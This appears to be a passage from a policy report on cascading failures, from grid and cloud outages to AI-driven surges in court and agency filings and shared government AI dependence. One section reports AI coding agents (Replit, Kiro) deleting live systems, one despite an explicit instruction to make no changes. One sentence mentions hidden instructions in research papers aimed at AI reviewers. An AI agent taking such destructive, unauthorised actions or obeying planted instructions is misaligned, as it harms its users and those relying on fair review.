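Smaller lines then failed one after another. Just before 4.06 p.m., a relay (a device that disconnects a line when it detects a short circuit) switched off another major line. The line had no short circuit, but its heavy current and low voltage together resembled one closely enough to trigger the relay. Within about seven minutes, the failure had spread across the north-east.

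The cascade was slow for an hour and then too fast for anyone to stop. According to the task force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), cutting off about 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before the relay acted could have prevented the wider blackout. That is less than 3 per cent of the load eventually lost. The operators had time to do this but didn't know they needed to.

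The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force blamed software problems as well as poor understanding of the system, poor tree trimming and weak diagnostic support from the regional coordinator. Parts of the United States had no power for two days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Cleveland lost water pressure because its pumps had no electricity, and New York's subway stopped.

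### July 2024: data centres that left the grid together

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a power line from lightning failed in Virginia and caused a short circuit. Such faults are often brief, for example when a branch brushes a wire, so a line's controls usually switch it back on to see whether the fault has gone. This one had not, and each attempt caused another dip in voltage. NERC's *Incident Review*, published by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, gives the time of each dip:

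| Dip | Seconds after the first | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The protective device fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | Both ends of the line try to reconnect |
| 3 | 15.9 | End A tries again |
| 4 | 21.3 | End B tries again |
| 5 | 76.2 | End A makes its last attempt |
| 6 | 81.7 | End B makes its last attempt |

No voltage dip lasted longer than 66 milliseconds. But many data centres in the area had a control that counted dips and typically moved the whole site to backup power after three within a minute. Staff then had to reconnect the site by hand. When the third dip came, after 16 seconds, about 1,260 MW of load left the grid and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, from some 60 data centres according to Data Center Dynamics.

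Each site protected its own equipment without communicating with the others. They acted together because they had similar rules and were exposed to the same dips. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between these counters and the line's repeated attempts to reconnect. If the line had waited more than a minute before each further round of attempts, a counter set to three dips a minute would never have reached its limit. Each rule made sense by itself, but nobody had checked how the rules would interact.

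The data centres ran on their own backup supply, so no customer lost power. But this left the grid with too much electricity, which raised its frequency and voltage, and operators had to bring the voltage down. They had prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station but not for so many customers disconnecting at once.

Another event followed in February 2025, and a larger one on 22 July 2026. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) describes how, in the July event, about 3,800 MW of demand left the grid in Virginia after part of a power line came loose. The first 2,970 MW left within 24 seconds. With less power flowing, the voltage rose, and just over a minute later another 1,099 MW left. PJM, the regional grid operator, attributes this second wave to the high voltage caused by the first.

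If PJM is right, the 2026 event was also a short cascade. Each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of about 0.37 MW in the second, so the losses were shrinking. PJM's findings are preliminary, and this figure is uncertain because the line's last two attempts to reconnect came 10 and 15 seconds before the second wave and may have contributed to it. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes, and the data centres moved back to the grid within 30.

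Six days before the 2026 event, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ordered NERC to write binding standards for such sites. PJM expects the first set by the end of 2026, but the rules on how data centres must respond to voltage dips will not follow until 2027.

Some of these data centres may have been running AI models, but a simple counter disconnected them, and it would have done the same at a data centre that ran none.

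### July 2024: one update and 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system. It released a faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 and withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Computers that had installed the update crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that 8.5 million were affected, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

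According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update contained a detection rule that used 21 inputs, while the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the 21st, it read memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed. In tests and earlier updates, the rules had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software had never tried to read it. The program that checked new rules was also built to expect 21 inputs.

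Customers could guard against bad releases of the main software by staying one or two versions behind. The faulty file came in a separate kind of update that bypassed this choice and went to every version released since February. An agency that stays on one version of an AI model could be similarly exposed if the supplier can still change the model's instructions or filters.

This was a common shock, so the damage depended on how many computers received the file. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, in which a small group of computers gets an update first. If the company had stopped the release after a first stage that reached 1 per cent of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed.

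Emergency services were among the first affected. Just after 1 a.m., staff at New Hampshire's 911 centre could see incoming calls but could not answer them, according to *New Hampshire 911 Determines Cause of Outage* (2024), from the state's Division of Emergency Services and Communications. The centre's backup system was taking calls normally by 3.30 a.m. Communications Daily (2024) reports problems with emergency dispatch computers in about half of US states. Dispatchers in Phoenix wrote down callers' details by hand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024). Alaska's state troopers gave the public other numbers to call.

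The outage also interrupted critical hospital care, according to the GAO (2024), the audit office of the US Congress. The Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions and disability benefits, closed its field offices that Friday and planned to reopen them on Monday. Federal News Network's *Crowdstrike outage* reports that the agency's telephone lines and many of its online services kept working. These organizations coped better where they had a second way to do the same task, even a slow one.

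CrowdStrike withdrew the file in 78 minutes, but recovery took far longer. Cho, Humphreys and colleagues (2024), in *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike’s Update*, report that some users could fix their computers by restarting them several times, while others had to take further steps. CrowdStrike had about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines back online by 29 July, ten days after the crash.

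Most large US airlines were nearly back to normal by Monday, but Delta cancelled almost 30 per cent of its flights that day and did not fully recover until Thursday. It cancelled more than 7,000 flights in total, according to Fortune (2024). Delta's chief executive said in a statement quoted by CIO Dive that one of the airline's crew-tracking tools could not process all the changes caused by the shutdown. The same shock hit every airline that used the software, but Delta's backlog then caused a second failure.

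### October 2025: an old plan and an empty address

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. Other programs find its database service, DynamoDB, through a list of internet addresses that must be kept up to date. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that the automatic system that maintained this list erased it for the Northern Virginia region late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time.

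One program regularly produced a new plan for the addresses. Three identical programs, which AWS calls Enactors, put the plans into effect. They worked independently in separate locations, so that the service could survive the loss of one. Two of them, here called A and B, then got in each other's way:

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the current one and started to apply it, but ran into unusual delays.
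2. Enactor B picked up a much newer plan and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. Enactor A, still relying on its earlier check, replaced B's plan with its own, which was now old.
4. Enactor B carried out its routine clean-up of old plans and deleted the one that A had just applied.

This left the address list empty and the records in a state that no Enactor could repair. Both programs had followed their rules, but the rules did not work safely together. A single Enactor could not have caused this conflict, so the copies that AWS had added for safety also made the failure possible. Perrow had warned that extra safety devices can have this effect.

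Engineers restored the list by hand after 2 hours and 37 minutes. But the event lasted 14 and a half hours, so more than four-fifths of it came after they had repaired the original fault:

| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11.48 p.m. | The address list becomes empty |
| 2.25 a.m. | Engineers restore it, and AWS's software tries to regain control of a large number of physical servers |
| 4.14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the overloaded control software |
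| 5.28 a.m. | The servers are available again, but a backlog of network settings builds up |
| 9.36 a.m. | Engineers turn off an automatic safeguard that is removing healthy machines from service |
| 10.36 a.m. | Network settings reach new machines at normal speed |
| 2.20 p.m. | AWS declares the event over |

The delay at 2.25 a.m. came from a queue that could not clear itself. Suppose the control software can reconnect 100 servers a minute, and each attempt expires after five minutes. A queue of 400 servers would clear, but in a queue of 10,000 most attempts would expire before their turn and rejoin the queue, so the software would stay busy but make little progress. AWS does not give the real numbers, but it describes the same pattern and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. Engineers had to reduce the demand before the queue could clear. A government agency could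 get stuck in the same way if claimants' AI agents refiled every claim left unanswered for a week.

Safeguards caused some of the later problems. An automatic health check tested new machines before their network settings had arrived, marked them as faulty and took them out of service. AWS had also designed its customer support site to keep working if an internal source of account data did not respond. During the outage, the source responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers for nearly three hours.

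The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*, and some callers to companies that used Amazon's call-centre software heard only busy tones. Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, also warned of problems with its online services. AWS disabled the address automation worldwide until it could fix the defect.

### Outages that AI agents triggered

A few outages began with the actions of AI agents, but the known ones stayed inside one company or service. One was the overload of a shared service at OpenAI on 4 July 2026. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database although he had told it to make no changes. He later recovered the data.

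The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had deleted and rebuilt part of a live system two months earlier. A tool that customers use to track their cloud spending was then unavailable for 13 hours in one region of China. Amazon disputed that AI was the cause and blamed an employee's overly broad access rights. Both explanations can be true, since the agent could delete that part of the system only because somebody had given it permission.

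In the Replit and Kiro cases, as with Knight Capital's faulty trading software, the damage was serious but did not make other agents fail. These cases are evidence that agents can start an outage, but not that an outage can spread from one agent to the next. Other cases may have gone unreported, because companies seldom explain their outages in full and an agent's changes can look like those of the employee whose account it used.

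### Where AI agents would behave differently

The automatic systems in the four main cases followed fixed rules, so engineers could reconstruct exactly what each one had done. The fixed rules helped them explain the failures more than predict them. Grid operators had not anticipated the loss of the Virginia data centres, even though the counters that caused it were simple enough to describe in a sentence. AI agents would be harder both to predict and to explain afterwards, because their response to the same event can change with their instructions, the model they run on and what they have just read.

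An AI agent might also prevent some failures. In 2003, other companies phoned FirstEnergy about signs of trouble while its alarms were silent. Relays and counters cannot use that kind of evidence, but an agent that followed both the calls and the network's measurements might have noticed that they conflicted with the lack of alarms.

AI agents could also find a way around a fault, whereas electric current follows the available lines whether or not they can carry it. But rerouting can fail if too many agents choose the same alternative. Suppose 1,000 agents lose a service they depend on, and three alternatives each have room for another 400. If the agents spread out evenly, there is room for all of them. If 600 choose the same alternative because their models tend to make the same choice, it fails. Those 600 agents and its regular users must then move to the other two, which have room for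 only 400 more after taking the other 400 agents. Measurements showing that language models make similar errors and choices suggest that the uneven case is realistic.

Slower decisions are also more likely to rely on outdated information. Enactor A caused damage because the situation had changed between its check and its action. If other systems change a record at random times, once a minute on average, a program that acts a tenth of a second after reading it will use outdated information about 0.2 per cent of the time. An AI agent that reasons for 30 seconds before acting will do so 39 per cent of the time. Databases can prevent this by rejecting a change if the record has changed since the agent read it, but emails and payment instructions usually have no such check.

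AI agents are also more likely to fail like AWS's account data than like a disconnected power line. Nearby equipment can easily detect a dead line, and backup systems often start when something stops responding. A language model that has gone wrong usually keeps answering, often in fluent and plausible text, so a backup triggered by a lack of response would not start.

Finally, CrowdStrike was able to withdraw its file, and AWS to switch off its automation everywhere, because each company controlled the relevant software. AI agents that belong to many organisations have no single operator who can stop them all, and they may create connections that aren't on any diagram, as OpenAI's agents did with their message boards.

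## What happens when the public's AI systems meet an agency's AI systems?

When AI lets people write claims, appeals and objections with little effort, a public body can receive more text than its staff can read. This can happen without any component failing or the people who file coordinating. If the body then uses AI to screen submissions, applicants' tools can adapt to the screening, and refusals lead to appeals. Courts have counted a steep rise in filings since chatbots became common, though researchers dispute how much of it AI caused. A race between filing and screening tools is still mostly a prediction, though there is some evidence of one in hiring and scientific publishing.

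### Why a nearly full office is fragile

In the simplest queue model, cases arrive at random and an office decides them one at a time, taking a random amount of time over each. The load, ρ, is the rate at which cases arrive divided by the rate at which the office can decide them. If ρ is below 1, the average number of cases in the system, including the current one, is

ρ/(1 − ρ).

At 95 per cent load this is 0.95/0.05 = 19 cases, and at 99 per cent it is 99. For a caseworker who can decide 20 cases a week, the model gives:

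| New cases a week | Load | Average number of open cases | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80% | 4 | under 2 days |
| 19 | 95% | 19 | 1 week |
| 19.8 | 99% | 99 | 5 weeks |
| 22 | 110% | grows by 104 a year | keeps growing |

Going from 19 to 19.8 cases a week adds only 4 per cent to the work but makes everyone wait five times as long. When cases arrive faster than an agency can decide them, the backlog keeps growing. An agency that can decide 1,000 cases a day and receives 1,100 adds 36,500 to its backlog in a year. If arrivals then dropped to 950 a day, it would need two years to clear that backlog.

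Longer submissions have the same effect as more submissions. A caseworker at 90 per cent load has nine open cases on average. If 5 per cent more cases arrive and each takes 5 per cent longer to read, the load rises to 99.2 per cent and the average to about 128 open cases. Real offices have some slack that the model lacks, because staff work overtime and applicants give up. A queue near full load also takes a long time to reach its average length.

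### Courts and tribunals

The best counts come from American federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners. From 2005 to 2022, people without lawyers were involved in about 23,210 new cases a year. That number rose to 27,370 in the 2023 fiscal year, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025, while the number of cases with lawyers on both sides hardly changed. Most of the growth was in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where writing the complaint is a large part of the work, and there was almost none in patent and securities cases.

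Self-represented cases also generated more work. By the second quarter of 2025, each averaged 23.3 docket entries (such as motions, responses and orders) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. Because there were also more of these cases, their total entries per court rose by 158 per cent. Lawyers may be adding to the work too, since entries per case rose by 23 per cent in cases with lawyers, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. Yet self-represented cases took no longer to finish than before the pandemic, so the courts had apparently absorbed the extra work.

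Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits* describes a Minnesota man whose handwritten complaint failed. He came back with a typed one and 50 additional filings that he had prepared with ChatGPT and Claude. The court dismissed the case again, but staff first had to read each filing and enter it in the public record.

Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise. They ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from before ChatGPT and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. If that share applied to all 41,490 self-represented cases in 2025, that would be about 7,500 cases, less than half of the increase of roughly 18,000. Either other causes contributed or many people used AI in ways a detector can't pick up, such as asking a chatbot whether they had a case.

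Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes household debt and the retreat of federal enforcement as other causes of the growth. Debt fits the figures poorly, because people who fall behind on payments usually end up in court as defendants, and nearly all the growth was among plaintiffs. The retreat of enforcement fits better, because the largest one-year jump came in 2025, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions. That left more people to sue for themselves.

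British employment tribunals, which hear disputes between workers and employers and charge claimants no fee, have a severe backlog. BCLP's *Record backlog at the Employment Tribunal in England and Wales* reports 68,192 open cases at the end of January 2026, up from 45,751 a year earlier. Over that year, nearly 50,000 cases arrived and the tribunals closed only 27,398. Other official series differ by several thousand cases, but all show rapid growth. About 70,000 cases were open by the end of June, according to Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which cites the Guardian.

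AI can explain only part of the backlog's growth. Roughly 30 per cent of it arose because the tribunals closed about 6,700 fewer cases than in the year before. Labour Hub's *‘Four years for a hearing’* (2026) reports that the number of judges is 19 per cent below its 2022 level. The tribunals were already overloaded in the year to March 2025, when they received 42,000 single claims and closed 32,000, according to Employment Tribunals' *Minutes of the National User Group meeting* (2025). Irwin Mitchell's *Employment Tribunals in crisis* (2026) denies that an unprecedented surge in claims caused the backlog.

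The president of the tribunals in England and Wales gives AI more weight as a cause of the rise in claims. Claims usually rise when a downturn leads to redundancies, but he sees "absolutely no sign" of that this time, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain's Employment Tribunal Backlog Hits 64,000 Cases as AI Drafted Claims Rise*. The article mentions a new employment law as another possible cause. It also describes a health service employee who used the chatbot Grok to draft a 282-page claim containing 67 allegations. He said he would rely on about a tenth of them but couldn't say which.

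AI's role is clearest in applications for interim relief, an emergency order that can keep a dismissed worker on the payroll until the full hearing. *Applications for interim relief* (2026), guidance from the two presidents of the Employment Tribunals, says that the whole of Great Britain used to have perhaps 20 applications a year. Most offices now receive about that many each month, often with signs of AI use. The guidance allows up to three hours for each hearing, so 20 hearings could take one office 60 hours a month. Most applications fail, but because they are urgent, the tribunals often postpone other people's hearings to make room.

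### Records requests, complaints and planning objections

Outside the courts, the evidence is more anecdotal. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, only 5 per cent above the previous peak, Media Drum World reports. Markson (2026), in *ICO publishes guidance to help public bodies handle AI-generated FOI requests*, notes record numbers at government departments as well. None of these figures shows how many requests people wrote with AI. mySociety's *New ICO guidance* (2026) quotes the Scottish commissioner, who attributes unprecedented numbers of requests to several factors.

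AI-generated freedom of information requests may strain agencies more through their length and confusion than through their number. The ICO, Britain's data regulator, says in *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) that some requests misquote the law and others need a lot of clarification before staff can start, while the legal deadline stays the same.

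The evidence on complaints, parking appeals and planning objections is testimony. The head of an association of council lawyers told the Guardian that complaints used to run to about two pages and are now mostly ten times as long, with the longest she knew of reaching 200 pages. An MP's caseworker estimated that half the emails her office receives involve AI. Both are experienced and were describing their own work, but nobody has checked their estimates against a sample of letters, and long letters are easier to remember, which could inflate estimates of typical length.

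A South African ombudsman for financial services describes AI-written complaints of 150 pages or more, often citing invented court cases that her staff have to look up. According to The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud’s desk*, the banks and insurers also use AI to reply, so her staff, who write their own decisions, have to read AI text from both sides.

### An organised campaign in Southern California

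Thousands of similar submissions can also come from one organiser. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, reported that the comments came through CiviClick, an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns, and that a public affairs consultant had taken credit for using it.

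When the district's staff contacted a sample of the people named, at least three said they had not written the message or knew nothing about it, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California Attorney General LA District Attorney to investigate AI* (2026). That is enough to justify an investigation, but not to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were false. Many may have come from residents who agreed to let the platform write for them.

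Planning Magazine writes that the emails swayed the decision. They may have, since the vote was so close, but the board was under other pressure too. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* describes a large opposition campaign by a coalition that included the country's largest gas utility and persuaded officials from dozens of cities to object. Somebody planned this campaign, so it is not an example of unintended coordination. The harm also differed from that of a backlog, because the board still made a decision but may have based it on false information about what residents wanted.

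### How filing and screening tools shape each other

An agency that cannot hire more staff may use AI to sort what arrives. Suppose it receives 1,000 claims a week, of which 800 are valid, and its staff can read them all. AI filing then adds 1,600 claims with no merit. The agency introduces a screen, applicants' tools find wording that gets past it, and the agency makes it stricter:

| Stage | Claims left for staff to read | Valid claims wrongly refused by the screen |
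|---|---|---|
| Before AI filing | 1,000 | 0 |
| AI filing, no screen | 2,600 | 0 |
| Screen stops 90% of empty claims and 10% of valid ones | 900 | 80 |
| Applicants adapt; it stops only 50% of empty claims | 1,620 | 80 |
| Stricter screen stops 85% of empty claims and 30% of valid ones | 830 | 240 |

In the last row, the staff's workload is lower than at the start, so the agency's own figures look good. But the screen now rejects 240 eligible applicants a week. Applicants who write without AI probably do worst, because the agency has adjusted its screen to polished applications.

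The refusals also create new work. With the first version of the screen, the agency refuses 1,700 claims a week. If AI drafts an appeal for every one, whoever hears the appeals has to read about 21 to find one valid claim. Refused applicants may also apply again. If they reapply with probability a, and the screen refuses a share f of claims each time, each original claim leads to 1/(1 − af) submissions on average. With f at 65 per cent, this average is 1.07 if one in ten refused applicants reapplies, and 2.4 if nine in ten do. If the agency responds to the extra volume with a stricter screen, it raises f, which increases the volume further.

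Screening out text because AI wrote it would be unfair and ineffective. The law firm Wiggin says a request for records remains valid however the applicant wrote it, although authorities may refuse repeated or coordinated requests. Georgetown Law cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged text by people writing in a second language. In another study it cites, paraphrasing AI text cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3 to 4.6 per cent. An applicant's AI agent could paraphrase a request in seconds.

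Public bodies have only begun to move towards such a race. Some British councils use AI to summarise documents and draft emails, according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'*. UA.News' *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints* adds that some are considering using it for first replies. Neither article describes a council that lets AI refuse a complaint.

### Stand-ins from publishing, software and hiring

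Other organisations that judge large numbers of submissions have measured more of this process. They are only stand-ins for public bodies, because a magazine or an employer can stop accepting submissions and a court usually can't. Shah and Levy recount that the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld closed to submissions in February 2023, when it was receiving five times its usual number.

At machine-learning conferences, where researchers review one another's papers, both authors and reviewers use AI. The NeurIPS conference received 9,467 papers in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, though the field was growing quickly before chatbots existed. Nature reported in November 2025 that Pangram, which sells AI-text detectors, had classified 21 per cent of the reviews for another large conference, ICLR 2026, as entirely AI-written. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei had already found 17 research papers with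 hidden instructions for AI systems to review them favourably.

Software projects receive both worthless and useful reports from people using AI. In July 2025, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, estimated that about a fifth of the security reports it received were worthless AI text. Only about 5 per cent of that year's reports had described a real vulnerability. The project stopped paying rewards for security reports at the end of January 2026. But a few months before that decision, a researcher using AI tools had sent a list of suspected defects that led to about 50 corrections, which the project would have missed if it had banned AI-written reports.

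*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied job applications on a freelance-work platform. Before language models, employers valued letters tailored to the job, because writing one took effort and stronger applicants put in more of it, but the letters later lost this value. In the model that Galdin and Silbert fitted to the data, removing this signal led employers to hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Officials who once took a careful letter as a sign of a serious grievance have lost that signal too.

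Applicants may also gain by using the same model that screens their applications. In simulations, Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang (*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, 2025) found that language models preferred CVs they had written themselves. Applicants who used the screener's model were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own CVs. If a benefits screen had this bias, claimants would have a reason to find out which model the agency used and switch to it.

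### Demand that cost used to keep out

Some of the new volume has merit. Many people with good claims never file them because the forms are hard and lawyers are expensive. Slaughter and May's *AI generated DSARs learnings from ICO guidance on FOIA requests* acknowledges that AI may help people who used to struggle with formal letters. American health insurance suggests how large this hidden demand could be. According to the health-policy organisation KFF, insurers on the federal marketplace refused about 73 million claims from providers in their networks in 2023. Patients appealed fewer than 1 per cent of them, but insurers reversed 44 per cent of the decisions they appealed.

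The people who appealed probably had better cases than most, so a smaller share would probably succeed if everyone appealed. But if AI raised the appeal rate to 10 per cent, insurers would face over seven million appeals, more than ten times as many as before, and many would deserve to win. Some insurers have already automated part of their claim reviews. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used a computer system to reject over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. No reliable count exists of how many patients now answer such refusals with AI-written appeals.

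Filing fees do not reliably screen out weak claims. British employment tribunals charged fees from 2013 until the Supreme Court struck them down in 2017. Claims fell by about two-thirds, but the share that succeeded did not rise, so the fees evidently kept out strong claims as well as weak ones.

In American courts, wider access has not yet brought better results. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) looked for features typical of AI writing in self-represented complaints. His court data overlap heavily with Shah and Levy's, so the two studies are not independent. Complaints with these features cited more law, but courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of them, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others. Habitual litigants don't explain the pattern, because 79.4 per cent of the plaintiffs who filed these complaints were appearing in the sample for the first time, compared with 70.2 per cent. The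 pattern doesn't mainly reflect the poorest claimants either, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent.

A higher dismissal rate may mean that AI led people with weaker cases to file when they otherwise wouldn't have, rather than that it made anyone's case worse. Cohen-Sasson also notes that if more people file and the same share win, more people get a remedy. Courts would still have to read many losing cases for each additional winner. The study found no significant difference in win rate between complaints with AI patterns and the rest, but wins were so rare that it could easily have missed one.

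### How one queue feeds the next

AI can also help an agency keep up. If a complaint takes two hours, half of it reading, and a reliable summary halves the reading time, the same staff can handle a third more complaints. They lose part of this gain if they have to check the summary against the original.

But faster decisions at one body can overload the next. Suppose an agency decides 1,000 cases a day and 5 per cent of applicants appeal. The tribunal receives 50 appeals a day, can hear 52, and has about 25 open cases on average. The agency then uses AI to decide 1,100 cases a day, which clears its own backlog but sends the tribunal 55 appeals a day. The tribunal's backlog now grows by nearly 1,100 cases a year, even though the tribunal and the quality of the agency's decisions haven't changed.

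Most people who want to bring a case to a British employment tribunal must first notify Acas, a public body that tries to settle disputes before they reach a tribunal. According to the minutes of the Employment Tribunals, Acas had received 71,000 requests by the end of September 2025, 26 per cent more than a year earlier, and took five weeks to assign a conciliator. Claimants do not have to notify Acas before applying for interim relief, an emergency procedure that displaces other hearings. Delays at Acas could therefore push some claimants towards interim relief, though no evidence shows that they have.

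An agency that speeds up its decisions can avoid overloading the tribunal if it also makes better ones. If the agency in the example used part of the time it saved to explain refusals and correct mistakes, and the appeal rate fell from 5 to 4.5 per cent, its 1,100 daily decisions would lead to 49.5 appeals, slightly fewer than before.

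## What happens when many public bodies depend on the same AI systems?

Public bodies that depend on the same AI systems can repeat one mistake in thousands of decisions, pass it to each other through shared records, or lose access to the same tool on the same day. In 2026 many American agencies lost access to a tool within days of each other, but nobody has shown that public services suffered much. Mistakes by older, simpler systems have done far more damage. In Australia and the Netherlands, they led to wrongful demands for money that continued for years, although lawyers, tribunals and courts all had chances to stop them.

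### How dependent are governments?

GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) counted 1,110 uses of AI at 11 American federal agencies in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. The number of uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose ninefold. A chatbot for thousands of staff and a trial with ten people each count as one use.

Each agency publishes an inventory of its AI uses. Reporters for FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* read the 2025 inventories of 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned the company Anthropic or its model Claude. Together with the agencies' own statements, they give a picture of what staff did with it:

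| Agency | Use of Claude | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | Summaries, drafting and translation in an internal chatbot | Thousands of staff |
| Treasury | Writing software | About 100 engineers |
| Office of Personnel Management | Summaries, drafting and decision support | Testing |
| NASA | Two chatbots for editing, explaining code and handling sensitive documents | One pilot, one planned |
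| Veterans Affairs | Reviewing possible cyberattacks | Listed without a stage |
| International Trade Administration | Research reports and charts | Planned |

These tools supported the staff who decide whether a person receives a benefit or a licence, but none of them made those decisions. Several were still on trial.

The inventories probably understate the dependence. They leave out the Defense Department, national security and most research, and they don't always name the model. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude. Veterans Affairs listed its tool under Andesite AI, a company that accessed Claude through Amazon's cloud. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) reports that industry sometimes brings AI to agencies instead of agencies starting the purchase themselves. An agency that acquires a product with a model inside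 it may not know the model is there.

The same few companies appear repeatedly in government AI projects, though nobody can calculate how concentrated the supply is because no inventory gives each supplier's share of the work. The Pentagon invited four companies to supply its most advanced models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The Guardian reported in 2025 that the British government's Humphrey tools for civil servants use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In 2024, Australia's government tested Microsoft's Copilot, which relies on OpenAI's models, with about 7,600 staff. A fault at one of these companies could therefore affect public bodies in several countries.

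### One error in thousands of decisions

A model that misreads a rule repeats the mistake in every case to which the rule applies, and another company's model may well make the same mistake. Appeals are a weak remedy for this kind of error. Suppose a model used by several agencies wrongly refuses 500 people a week. If 5 per cent of them appeal and all of those win, tribunals correct 25 cases a week, and 475 people remain wrongly refused, or 24,700 over a year. Each tribunal sees only a few cases, spread over different judges, and may not notice that they have the same cause. A single correction to the model stops the error everywhere, but somebody has to recognise the pattern and have the authority to change the system.

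Errors can also persist after they are corrected if other bodies have copied them. Suppose an agency sends a wrong fraud mark to three other bodies and later withdraws it. If each body independently has an 80 per cent chance of deleting its copy, all three copies are deleted in about 51 per cent of cases (0.8³). Almost half of the people affected still have a fraud mark somewhere, although the agency that made the mistake considers the matter closed.

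### Robodebt

Australia used its Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes described how it worked in a July 2023 report. Claimants had to declare their income every fortnight, while the tax office held a total for the year. If the figures did not match and the person did not supply payslips, the benefits agency divided the yearly total evenly across the fortnights and used the result to calculate a debt.

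Averaging income over the year gives the wrong answer for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman receives benefits and earns nothing for half the year, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half. She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she appears to have been overpaid by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she received them. She gets a demand for A$5,850, although she owed nothing.

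Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask an employer for the missing records. By late 2016 the agency was sending about 20,000 letters a week, and claimants had to find the payslips themselves, sometimes from jobs several years earlier. If someone did not answer, or the letter went to an old address, the agency issued a debt based on the average.

The wrong figure then moved on. The agency deducted it from later benefits, took it from tax refunds or passed it to private debt collectors, who pursued the amount they received. Several people outside this process did question the calculation:

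| Date | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Government lawyers warn that averaging does not fit the law | The scheme starts the next year |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member, Terry Carney, rules that averaging alone cannot prove a debt | The agency does not appeal and continues the scheme |
| April 2017 | The national ombudsman reports on the scheme but does not settle whether it is lawful | The government cites the report in its defence |
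| February 2019 | Madeleine Masterton challenges her debt in court | The agency reduces it to zero before a judge can rule |
| September 2019 | The government's senior legal adviser concludes that averaging is not enough | Officials prepare to end the practice |
| November 2019 | The government announces that it will stop raising debts from averages alone | Eight days later the Federal Court declares Deanna Amato's debt invalid, with the government's consent |

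The practice ended 32 months after Carney's ruling and about five years after the first legal warning. Carney's level of the tribunal heard such cases in private and did not publish its decisions. If the agency had appealed, a higher level would have published a ruling that other claimants could use. Instead, the agency accepted each defeat, which kept the error in place for everyone else. The Royal Commission also found that officials had misled the ombudsman.

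In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government repaid about A$750 million that it had collected and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, then a further A$475 million in 2025. Former claimants told the Royal Commission that they had come to fear the benefits agency. This matters for the agency's stability because people who fear it may not claim what they are owed.

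### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority also pays childcare benefits, and during the 2010s it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded back far more than they owed. A parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove she had paid her own €500 contribution might have to return all of it.

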